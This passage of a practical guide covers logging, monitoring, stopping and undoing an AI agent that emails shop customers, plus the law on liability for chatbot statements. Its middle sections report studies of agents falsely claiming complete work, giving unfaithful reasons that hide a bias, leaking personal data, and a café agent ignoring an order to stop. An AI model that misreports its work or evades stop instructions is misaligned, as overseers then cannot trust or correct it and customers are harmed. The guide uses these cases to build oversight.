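             they're ready for autumn. Take 10% off with BOOT-7Q2."
tool calls   create_code, £6.00, key b-3306-code: created 15:00:09
             send_email, key b-3306-email: accepted 15:00:14
checks       discount limits: pass
             price and code match database: pass
             automated reviewer 5, given product data: pass
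             orders checked again 15:00:13: none
human        no approval required (rule 3: gifts up to £15)
delivery     delivered 15:00:17, according to the email service
outcome      order o-5518 on 6 Oct, £6.00 off at checkout
```

The log has to include a copy of the data the model used to write the email. If it only linked to the product page and somebody corrected that page the next day, a claim the model had taken from the old version would look invented.

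The program should write each log entry as it runs, recording the email request before sending it and the email service's response afterward. If it crashes in between, the log shows a request without a result, and an employee can use the idempotency key to check with the email service whether the message went out. The program should also log runs that send nothing. Otherwise, a customer it skipped because she had already bought the boots would look the same as one whose run had crashed.

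### Finding everyone who received the same claim

The employee sees that the product data listed the boots as waterproof, so the mistake came from supplier file F-212. If that field had been empty, he would have suspected the language model and searched for other messages by the same version. Instead, he searches for every delivered message that used the file and made the claim:

```
find records where
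    product data came from F-212
    and message contains "waterproof"
    and delivery = delivered
```

Suppose he finds 300 messages about 14 products, and 40 of the recipients later bought one. He asks the supplier which of the 14 are waterproof, then writes first to the buyers whose shoes may leak. Searching only for messages about the boots would have missed the other 13 products, while searching all sent emails for "waterproof" would also have returned thousands of true claims.

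The automated reviewer passed the email because it checked the claim against the same faulty file. The shop can see this in the record too, so it knows it can't rely on that check to find the other wrong messages.

### When agents report work they haven't done

The delivery status in the record comes from the email service, because the agent's own report is not good evidence that it finished the job.

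*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes an experiment in February 2026 in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its local email program. It then claimed the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The researchers didn't try to estimate how common such failures were.

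*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents give a false account of their work. The study had 12 recent models review folders of files in 1,140 runs and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. In 67.9% of runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 covered every file in 39 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in another 36.

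A shop might well ask an agent to review its weekly sample of 598 messages. Before accepting a report of "no errors", the shop should use the tool-call log to count how many of those messages the agent opened.

In customer-service tests, Advani found that agents claimed success in almost half of failed airline and shop runs, but in only 3% of failed telecoms runs. The simulated telecoms customers could check the result themselves, which might explain the difference. But this was the only set of tests where customers could check, so the cause might be something else about telecoms. A shopper who is wrongly told that her refund is on its way can't tell that the claim is false until the refund fails to arrive.

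Reports made during a task can be wrong too. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) required agents in simulated telecoms support to state in every reply how far the task had progressed. GPT-5.5 was usually right before it made any changes and after it had finished, but it was right no more than about 12% of the time in between. GPT-6 Astra was always right in the middle of a task, apart from formatting errors, but only 48% of the time once the task was complete, when its mistaken reports named an earlier stage. Some of these tasks ended with a transfer to a human, and the model may not have counted those as complete. Still, a program that relied on such reports might keep the agent running after it had emailed the customer, and the agent might send a second email.

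The shop should therefore compare its decision records with records that the agent doesn't write:

- For an email, the email service's delivery record. "Accepted" only means that the service took the message, which may still have an invented address, as most of AI Village's emails did.
- For a discount, the code in the shop's database and the amount taken off at the checkout.
- For a refund, the payment company's list of refunds.

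The shop should also check that every payment has a decision record, because a payment without one means that something can pay out money without logging the decision.

The agent must also be unable to edit the log. Ash and the other agents could change any file in their workspace, including their memory and instructions. *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* (Agarwal, Amini and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from IBM, calls for tamper-evident logs. One way to build such a log is to give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match.

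### A stated reason may not be the cause

The record for the boots doesn't include the language model's explanation of what it wrote. A shop could ask the model for one and store it, but the explanation might leave out what influenced the model.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave models pairs of loan applications that differed in one detail. In one pair, that detail was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, saying his good credit outweighed the same debts. It didn't cite religion as a reason in either answer.

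A model's decision can change by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested 2,500 pairs and counted how often it changed in each direction. Chance alone would produce about as many changes one way as the other. Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision had changed. The effect is small and the model is old. But if a shop's agent favoured a group of customers to the same extent when it gave discounts, 370 more of every 10,000 customers in that group would get one, and the agent's stated reasons would probably not reveal why.

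The shop can run the same kind of test on its stored inputs. It takes a few thousand records, changes one detail in each, and runs the original and changed records through the same version of the model, if the supplier still offers it. The boots discount is easier to explain, because the expected profits in the record are the actual basis for the choice.

### Recording what people decide

If the agent proposes a £200 credit and an employee approves £80, the record needs both figures. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that stores the agent's proposal separately from the human decision. Its agents help run the software that recommends products to customers. When a job to train a recommendation model fails, an agent reads the error logs, diagnoses the fault and drafts a change to the settings. The system records the diagnosis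 and the draft before an operator approves, rejects or replaces them.

Ao and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a person at this point. Some diagnoses made sense on their own but broke business rules that the agent couldn't see. Operators also had reasons, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze, that nobody had written down where the agent could find them. A log that held only the final setting wouldn't show whether the operator had corrected a bad diagnosis or overruled a good one because of a campaign. The shop's record should therefore include a short reason from the employee, such as "courier has already paid her £120". It should also show what was on the employee's screen, since some approval tools let people approve a draft without opening it.

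The evidence that this works is thin. The pilot lasted eight days in March 2026, with 16 runs from two test accounts. Nine runs finished, and one was still waiting for an answer when the pilot ended. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that these are too few runs to estimate how often operators approve a proposal or how long they take. The system ignores a repeated click on the same answer, but if "approve" and "reject" arrive through different channels, it stores both without guaranteeing their order. A shop's log should therefore mark which answer took effect.

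The agents at Tencent also found a product whose actual weight in the ranking was 67 times lower than the weight the operators had set, because a separate system that limits traffic had changed it. Someone who read only the settings would have believed the higher figure. For the same reason, the record for the boots includes both the discount the agent requested and the amount taken off at the checkout.

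### A shared format

An agent's records often come from several programs. OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* gives the example of three programs that store the language model's name under "model", "llm_model_name" and "openai.request.model". An employee who searched for only one of these field names would miss the records that use the others.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, is working on standard field names. A *span* is its term for the record of one operation, such as a tool call. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. The difference matters when a supplier releases a new version under an old name. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's own steps.

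Both documents still have the status "Development". In May, Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that the core concepts had settled but that names and structures could still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August. A shop can already use the names if it notes in each record which version it followed. It will probably need its own fields for customers' consent, the offers it considered and the employee who approved a credit.

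### Personal data in the logs

At 100,000 records a week, the shop would have 5.2 million after a year, each containing a customer's purchases and a message to her. The text that helps most in an investigation is also the most sensitive. OpenObserve notes that the standard conventions don't capture prompts and outputs by default. But without the text of the messages, the employee couldn't have searched for "waterproof".

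The shop can split each record into two parts. The short part holds the customer number, versions, data sources, amounts, check results and delivery status. The full part holds the customer's data, the prompt and the message, and the shop deletes it sooner.

How soon the shop can delete the full part depends on how long faults stay hidden. If a fault affects five customers a week and one in 50 of them complains, then after 13 weeks 65 people have received a wrong message, and there is about a 27% chance (0.98⁶⁵) that none of them has complained. A shop that deletes the full part after 13 weeks will therefore sometimes lose the first wrong messages before it learns of the fault. It could still use the short part to find everyone whose message drew on file F-212, but it couldn't tell which of those messages called a product waterproof. The law also requires companies to keep some records and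 delete others, as a later section explains.

Redaction can hide the fault an investigator is looking for. If the log had replaced all purchases with "removed", nobody could have seen the maternity jeans that revealed the mix-up between the two customers numbered 4817. The shop can instead store a fingerprint (a code calculated with a secret key) of the email address from each system. Two different fingerprints would show the mix-up without revealing either address. Customers' own writing is harder to redact, because a survey answer can contain a phone number or mention an illness anywhere.

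Most support staff need only the message and its outcome, so the shop can limit access to the full records to a few investigators and log each time one of them opens a record. It should also keep AI agents from accessing the full records. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email. When he asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including that number, a bank account number and medical details.

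### Which measures should raise an alarm?

A person or program has to watch the log. Otherwise, on the night when the agent promised free returns, the shop could have stored 4,800 complete records by morning without anyone learning of the mistake. The shop could start with the six measures below. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real shop would set them from its own history.

| Measure | Normal level | Alarm | Possible fault |
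|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per abandoned basket | 1 | Below 0.95 or above 1.02 over an hour | Skipped customers or duplicates |
| Discounts, credits and goodwill refunds | About £714 an hour | £1,500 in an hour | A bad edit or discount rule |
| Promises without a matching code or payment | None | Any that are more than an hour old | A false report of success |
| Runs with missing customer data | 1% | 3% over an hour | A failed import |
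| Phrases that were rare last week | Almost none | One phrase in 5% of the latest 100 messages | A change in the instructions or model |
| Complaints about the same product or data file | One a week at most | Two in a week | A rare fault |

The alarm for new phrases would have caught the promise of free returns within about ten minutes, the time the shop takes to send 100 messages. It would also go off after a deliberate change, but the employee who made the change could confirm it at once. To count related complaints, the shop has to attach each complaint to its decision record, so that software can group complaints that different employees have answered.

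Missing data should trigger an alarm because a program can run without them and report no error. Before one training job at Tencent, a check found three data faults, including a payment table with no entries for January. According to Ao and colleagues, without the check the job would have finished normally and produced a corrupted model.

The list of measures should stay short. If each measure raises a false alarm once every 100 days, six measures will produce one about every 17 days, which is few enough for people to investigate each one properly. Sixty measures would produce more than one every two days, and people would soon ignore them.

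Agarwal and colleagues also propose measuring how long a company takes to detect and repair a failure. The shop can calculate this from the times of the first wrong message and the fix. On the night of the free returns, an alarm sent to an inbox that nobody opened before six would have saved no time. An alarm has to wake somebody up or pause the agent, and the next section covers how.

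## How can a faulty run be stopped and undone?

When an alarm goes off, the shop's options for each action depend on how far that action has got. The shop can delete messages waiting in its queue, but it can't take back the ones customers have read.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent's operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Issuing a discount code meets all three conditions while the email containing the code is still in the queue, but it no longer meets the third once the shopper has read the email.

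The table applies these classes to the shop, assuming that it holds each message for 30 minutes and that its codes last seven days.

| How far the action has got | What the shop can still do | Time window | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the queue | Delete it | 30 minutes | Restorable |
| Code that no customer has received | Cancel it | Until the email leaves | Restorable |
| Unused code in a delivered email | Cancel it and tell the customer | Until she uses it, at most seven days | Compensable |
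| Unspent account credit | Reverse it and tell the customer | Until she spends it | Compensable |
| Redeemed discount or paid refund | Accept the loss, or ask her for the money | No fixed limit, but she can refuse | Hard to recover |
| Delivered email | Send a correction | Best before she acts on the email | Irreversible |
| Another customer's data in a delivered email | Tell both customers and ask the recipient to delete it | As soon as possible | Irreversible |

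Some of these ratings are debatable. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings for real tools, with an AI model proposing most of the answers, and 75 matched. The review put the tool in a higher class in 67 of the other 73 cases. One source of disagreement was whether an outsider might have seen the change, so the shop should record its assumption about that.

### Limiting the damage in advance

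A delay before sending gives the shop time to delete a bad message. At about ten messages a minute, a 30-minute delay keeps some 300 messages in the queue. The program that empties the queue might look like this:

```
once a minute:
    for each message held for at least 30 minutes:
        if the stop switch is on or can't be read: send nothing more
        if the message is over 3 hours old: delete it and report
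        if the customer has ordered since leaving the basket: delete it
        if 15 messages have gone out this minute: wait
        create the discount code, fill it in and send the message
```

The program creates the code last, so deleting a held message leaves no unused code behind.

A delay only helps if the shop finds the fault before the delay runs out. On the night of the free returns, the alarm for new phrases would have gone off at about 22:10 if it had checked messages as they entered the queue. If the alarm had also stopped the queue, no customer would have received the false promise. If it had instead woken an employee who stopped the queue at 22:55, about 250 emails would have gone out and another 300 would still have been in the queue. Without an alarm, the delay would have let the shop stop only the last 300 of the 4,800 emails.

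With the delay, the shopper who left her boots at 14:00 would hear from the shop at 15:30 instead of 15:00, and she might have bought a pair elsewhere by then. Each tenth of a percentage point that the delay takes off the 14% chance of a sale costs the shop £480 a week across its 20,000 discounts. If the chance fell to 12.5%, the discounts would no longer earn anything extra. The shop can measure the effect by delaying the emails of a random half of its customers. It can also avoid most of the loss by starting the agent after 30 minutes instead of an hour, so that the email still leaves at 15:00. The agent would then write some messages for shoppers who come back and buy in the meantime, and the program would delete those.

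In a *staged release*, the shop tries a new version on a small share of customers and expands it only if the measurements stay within limits. A week's trial at 1% exposes 1,000 of the 100,000 customers. If the edit about free returns had gone through such a trial, about 48 people would have received the promise overnight. The chance that none of them complained would have been 38%, so an employee still has to read the trial's messages.

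A trial of this size is good for finding faults that affect every message but poor for measuring smaller changes. If the new version doubled the error rate to 1%, an employee who read all 1,000 messages would expect to find ten errors instead of five, and a rule to stop at ten would catch the change only about half the time. The trial can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects only a brand that appears in five baskets a week, there is a 95% chance that none of those baskets will be in the trial.

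A staged release also delays improvements. If the new version would earn an extra £700 a week, limiting it to 1% of customers for a week costs the shop £693. The method works only for changes the shop makes itself. A failed data import, or a new model that the supplier releases under an old name, reaches every customer at once.

*Rate limits* cap how fast the agent can send messages. A limit for each recipient would have held back most of the café agent's "EMERGENCY" emails. The program's overall limit of 15 messages a minute would slow an agent that was sending duplicates in a loop, but up to 15 a minute would still go out until somebody stopped it. The overall limit would not have stopped the free returns, because those emails went out at the normal rate. It can also delay good messages on a busy day. If a sale produces 30 abandoned baskets a minute for four hours, the queue grows by 3,600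 messages, and the last shoppers would wait about four hours for a reminder. The program would delete many of these reminders as out of date, so an employee should raise the limit before a planned sale.

An alarm can stop the agent automatically when a measure leaves its normal range. With the six measures suggested earlier, the shop would expect a false alarm about every 17 days. If each one stopped the agent for eight hours overnight, the shop would lose at most about £340 of the extra profit from discounts, plus whatever the plain reminders earn. That seems a reasonable price for preventing 4,800 false promises. But the agent shouldn't stop automatically for an alarm about skipped customers, since it would then skip even more of them. A person should have to restart the agent, even if it stopped because of the hourly discount budget, which would otherwise reset by itself.

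The shop also needs a *stop switch* that works outside the agent. Telling an agent to stop is not enough. The café's agent impersonated a second employee after someone had told it not to. The switch should be a setting that ordinary software checks and the agent can't change. It has to block new runs, tool calls by current runs, and messages waiting in the queue. If it blocked only new runs, the 300 finished messages would still go out. As a second switch, an employee can cancel the agent's access key at the email service, which works even if the shop's own program has crashed. Night staff need permission to use both switches, which the shop should test regularly.

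### Restoring the database doesn't recall the email

If the shop restores its database in the morning from a 22:00 backup, the overnight changes disappear from the database, but the email is still in the shopper's inbox, and she may have bought the boots because of it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own information, which its operator can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which the operator can reverse only in part. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines a rollback as both restoring a saved state and offsetting each outside effect that has happened since that state was saved.

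Restoring the backup would also remove the night's genuine orders. Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem by having an agent edit a file, adding a later edit by someone else, and then restoring the original. The later edit was lost in all eight trials. In a database test, they let the program reverse the agent's change only if nobody had altered the same record since. This kept the later change every time, but left that record for a person to sort out. The shop can likewise check each credit and reverse it only if the customer hasn't spent it.

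Restoring the database could cause the agent to send the emails again, because it may treat the same baskets as new if the records of the night's messages are gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists duplicated actions after a restart as one of their failures. Idempotency keys would prevent repeat emails only until the keys expire.

### Compensating actions

A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets one that can't be undone. The idea comes from databases, which normally treat a group of changes as a single *transaction*, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An open transaction can lock records that other people need. This is acceptable for a fraction of a second, but a long transaction can keep them waiting.

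Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, each with a compensating transaction. The database can do other work between the steps. If the series stops partway, the database runs the compensating transactions for the steps already completed. They suggested that even a posted letter could be compensated for by sending a second letter explaining the problem.

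At the shop, one run might add a £10 credit, create a discount code and send the email:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a £10 credit | Reverse the credit |
| 2 | Create a discount code | Cancel the code |
| 3 | Send the email | Send a correction |

If the email service rejects the message, the program cancels the code and then reverses the credit. The program sends the email last because it is the hardest step to offset. If it sent the email first and then failed to create the code, the shopper would have an offer that didn't work.

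The effects of each step in a saga are visible before the whole saga finishes. The credit appears in the shopper's account as soon as the first step ends, and she could spend it before the program tries to reverse it. So the compensating action needs its own check, and an employee has to handle cases where the action fails.

### Tests of undo for AI agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action in advance, so a language-model agent should act first and the user should be able to undo the action. Their software looks up the reverse of each action in a table, which developers can fill in themselves. If the table has no entry, a language model suggests one, and the software records whether it worked. The aim is for the model to be wrong about each kind of action at most once, but a single mistake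 could do a lot of damage if the action is a message to 100,000 people.

Patil and colleagues noted that people can't unsend an email after some time. For such actions, they proposed limiting the agent's access, for instance by letting it read emails but not send them. That limit would be useless for an agent whose job is to send reminders. Patil and colleagues reported no test results.

*SagaLLM* (2025) adapted sagas to groups of AI agents. A language model plans the work in advance and chooses a compensating action for each step. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, moved the recovery into ordinary software:

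1. The software records every tool call and its result in a log.
2. When a call fails, it tries again if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another tool that could do the job.
3. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse order and finds a compensating action for each completed call. Developers can specify these actions in advance, or a language model can choose them.
4. It runs the compensating actions and tells the agent what happened.

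In the hardest test run by Perera and colleagues, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the booking system always rejected the third. To succeed, the agent had to cancel the first two bookings. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. When the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers were comparing their own software with a version of SagaLLM that they had to repair. But the results give a shop little reason to trust any of these systems with its customers.

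Automatic recovery can also do too much. In another test, where one machine in a schedule had permanently broken down, SagaLLM had no limit on its attempts and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. If those had been correction emails, the recovery would have been far worse than the original fault.

RAC also treats a tool as having no lasting effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool, so an email tool with no listed correction would count as harmless. It is safer to treat any unrecognised tool call as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do.

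The flight test began when the booking system reported an error. On the night of the free returns, every tool call succeeded, so software triggered by reported errors would not have acted. RAC can also check for errors in meaning if a developer describes them in a prompt, but a language model would then have to detect that the returns policy was false. *UndoBench* (2026) also concentrates on technical failures. It runs each of 36 tasks from eight areas of business with and without a fault, to separate an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task.

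Few systems in use offer compensation. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public reports on 50 systems for running agents. Of the 38 in practical use, 34 had some form of rollback but only two had any compensation, and neither reached the review's highest level of evidence for it. A shop buying agent software should therefore ask what its undo feature does about emails already sent.

### After a faulty run

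Suppose the shop had no delay or alarm on the night of the free returns, and an employee discovers the promise at six in the morning. The shop should then take these steps in order:

1. **Stop.** The employee uses the stop switch, which also holds any follow-up emails that would repeat the promise.
2. **Preserve the logs.** She copies the decision records, the instructions and the queue before anyone repairs anything, and suspends the automatic deletion of old records.
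3. **Find those affected.** She searches the decision records for every message written under the faulty instructions, then separates customers who have since ordered from those who haven't.
4. **Decide whether to honour the offer.** A manager compares the cost of keeping the promise with the harm of withdrawing it, and takes advice on whether the law leaves the shop a choice.
5. **Correct.** The shop cancels or reverses what it still can, then writes to customers, starting with those who have ordered.
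6. **Verify.** An employee checks the corrections against the email service's records and any refunds against the payment company's. She also runs some of the night's baskets through the repaired agent without sending the results.
7. **Restart in stages.** The agent starts again with 1% of customers. If the shop has been stopped until noon, about 3,600 more baskets will be waiting, and it should drop the reminders that are out of date instead of sending them all at once.

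The fourth step may be cheaper than it looks. If 10% of the 4,800 recipients buy something, a quarter of those return it, and postage costs £4, free returns would cost the shop £480. Honouring the promise is probably better than telling 4,800 people that it was false. An 80% discount would cost much more. About 960 of the night's emails would have included a code, and if half of those customers bought the boots, the shop would lose £8,640, so it would need to cancel the unused codes quickly.

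A person should approve the correction because it is another mass message, written in a hurry for people who have already received a bad one. If the agent writes it from the same faulty instructions, it may repeat the promise. If the list of recipients is wrong, the shop could withdraw an offer from thousands of people who never received it. The agent can help draft the correction, but the shop should send everyone the same text, because an employee can read one message in a minute, while reading 4,800 individually written apologies would take 40 hours. The employee should also compare the number of recipients with the decision records, check a few names, and send the first 50 emails before the rest.

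Some errors don't need a correction. If an email misspelt the name of the boots, a second email about the spelling would only waste the customer's time.

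## What does the law require of the company?

The shop is responsible for what its agent tells customers, much as it would be for an email from an employee. Britain's competition regulator takes this view, and decisions in Canada and Germany about chatbots and search summaries support it. None of those decisions involved an agent that messages customers without human review, and two may still change on appeal. The rules on consent, disclosure and automated decisions often depend on where the customer lives, so a shop that sells abroad may have to follow several sets of rules.

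### Who answers for what the agent writes?

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied for the lower fare within a week, but the airline refused to pay the difference.

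The tribunal treated this as *negligent misrepresentation*. The customer has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

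Air Canada also wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a gesture of goodwill. The tribunal refused because Moffatt had not accepted the coupon. A shop that credits a customer's account with £10 as an apology shouldn't assume that this settles her claim.

The decision is a weak precedent. A small claims tribunal decided the case on written submissions. The passenger had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a company that produced suitable terms might do better.

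A shopper who bought the boots because the agent called them waterproof could make a similar argument. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires goods to match their description whether or not the seller was at fault, so it wouldn't help the shop much to argue that it wasn't careless because the description came from its supplier's file. A customer who deleted the email unread has no such legal claim.

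A German case is closer to the shop's position because nobody had to prove a loss. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment, which describes three answers from the chatbot on the company's website. The answers described the company's two directors, doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, as medical specialists. Neither director had completed specialist training, and two of the three titles in the answers don't exist.

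Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decided what it answered. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on material that did not contain the error. The court accepted that nobody took part in the individual answers, but still treated them as the company's own commercial conduct because Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and could control what it said. As evidence of that control, the court cited how easily the company had fixed the fault after the complaint, by instructing the chatbot to answer neutrally and adding a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist".

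The court added that Aesthetify should have prevented the error before launch, since patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. It rejected the argument that people know they need to check a chatbot's answers, because many trust a computer more than a person. Fixing the chatbot didn't end the case, because the company had refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for any repeat. The court therefore ordered it to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

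This reasoning would apply at least as well to a headless customer agent. The court left open whether a company is liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions, but the shopper who left the boots in her basket hasn't asked anything. The court applied especially strict standards because the case involved health, so a judge might expect less foresight from a shoe shop. Even so, a shop can easily foresee that its agent will write about prices, returns and whether boots are waterproof. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not yet final, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

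### When the agent writes about somebody else

In the best-known German ruling, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The case concerned a publisher that had no dealings with the AI. A search for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced the answer that yes, it was known for dubious practices. The summary linked the publisher to unrelated companies and cited an article that didn't mention it.

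On 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims. Earlier rulings had protected search engines because search engines only direct people to other websites, but the court found that the summary was Google's own statement. Google's AI had worded and structured the summary, which included claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google argued that users could follow the links and check, but the court said that being able to disprove a statement doesn't usually remove liability for it. The publisher had already complained, so the court didn't have to decide whether Google's duty to check the summary began only with a complaint.

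The ruling is an interim injunction. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was preparing to appeal in June. The ruling concerns harm to a company's reputation and awards no damages to anyone who believed the summary. It matters most to the hypothetical shop if the agent writes about other businesses. For example, if the agent told a shopper that a rival's boots fall apart in the rain, the rival could rely on similar reasoning.

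The exact words would matter in such a dispute. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publisher and its subsidiary lost on two claims. One concerned an accusation that neither summary contained, though some readers might have inferred it. A shop that had kept only the subject lines of its emails couldn't show that an alleged statement was missing from them.

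In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) compares the Munich and Hamm rulings with decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and argues that German courts are reaching similar conclusions under different laws. He concludes that any company that places a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. The rulings don't go that far. The Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the case because, as PPC Land notes, the summary was not false. But the Canadian tribunal and the courts in Hamm and Munich all refused to let a company blame its software, so a shop would be unwise to rely on that defence.

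### What British regulators expect

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, published its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance, a company is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent. The company therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming its software supplier, though it may be able to recover some of its losses under its contract with that supplier.

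A company that breaks UK consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can use its new direct enforcement powers against conduct by AI agents in the same way as conduct by people. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the CMA's guidance on AI agents is not legally binding, but companies must still follow the statutes behind it.

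The CMA gives the example of an agent that runs a marketing campaign. Its prices must include all unavoidable charges, and its offers and price reductions must be genuine. An email that advertised the boots at 10% off would break this rule if the discount code didn't work. So would a false warning that only two pairs were left, and the CMA could act on it even if no customer complained.

An agent may also refuse customers refunds they are owed because it ignores the company's extended returns period. Repeated refusals would be a legal problem, even if each message was polite. The CMA wants companies to correct such faults quickly, especially when an agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers.

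### Must the shop honour a mistaken discount?

An agent might send a shopper a code for 80% off £60 boots when the shop intended 10%. Whether she can have them for £12 depends mainly on how far the order has got and whether she realised the code was a mistake.

In English law, a contract needs an offer and an acceptance. Courts usually treat an advertisement or a price on a shelf as an invitation to buy. The customer makes the offer when she places her order, and the shop then accepts or declines it. Many online shops state in their terms that they accept an order only when they dispatch the goods. Such a shop could cancel unused discount codes, decline the orders it hasn't yet accepted and refund any payments for them. It could still face action from the Competition and Markets Authority if it kept advertising discounts it didn't honour.

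If the shop has already accepted the order, it can escape the contract only in limited circumstances. One is a *unilateral mistake*, where one side is wrong about a term and the other side knows it. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when it meant the same price per piece. The trade sold skins by the piece, and the earlier negotiations had used prices per piece, so the court held that the buyer must have realised the error and that there was no binding contract.

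An 80% code is a harder case because shops sometimes sell off old stock at that discount. A shopper who bought one pair for £12 could plausibly say she took it for a clearance sale. The shop would have a better argument against someone who ordered 40 pairs after posting on a forum that the code was obviously a mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers at S$66 each from a website that normally charged S$3,854. Singapore's Court of Appeal found that they had known about the error, so the contracts were void even though the website had automatically confirmed the orders.

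A court also has to decide what the shop intended, which is harder when a program made the offer. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer on the winning side knew and intended when he wrote his program, and it let the trades stand. Singapore's decisions don't bind English courts, though English judges may find them persuasive.

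By the same logic, the shop would want to prove what it had told its agent to do. A written maximum of 10%, and a decision record showing that a misread data field had produced the 80%, would be good evidence of a mistake. If the shop had let the agent offer "whatever it takes" to recover a sale, it would have little such evidence. The British business owner whose chat assistant reportedly agreed to 80% off would have needed different evidence, because the customer had bargained for the discount. The owner would have had to show that the customer knew the assistant had no authority to grant it, or that the terms still allowed the owner to decline the order.

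British customers who change their minds about an online purchase can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery. The shop can make them pay the return postage if it told them so beforehand, unless it has agreed to bear the cost. A customer who ordered after reading the agent's email, which falsely promised free returns, could argue that the shop had agreed.

Even if a mistaken promise isn't part of a contract, a customer may recover about as much as if it were. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal didn't enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract, but it calculated damages from the lower fare, so the airline had to pay back most of the difference.

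### Can software make the decision alone?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, limits decisions that software makes without human involvement. It applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing to pay a customer money she is owed would probably qualify, but deciding whether to offer her £6 off a pair of boots probably wouldn't.

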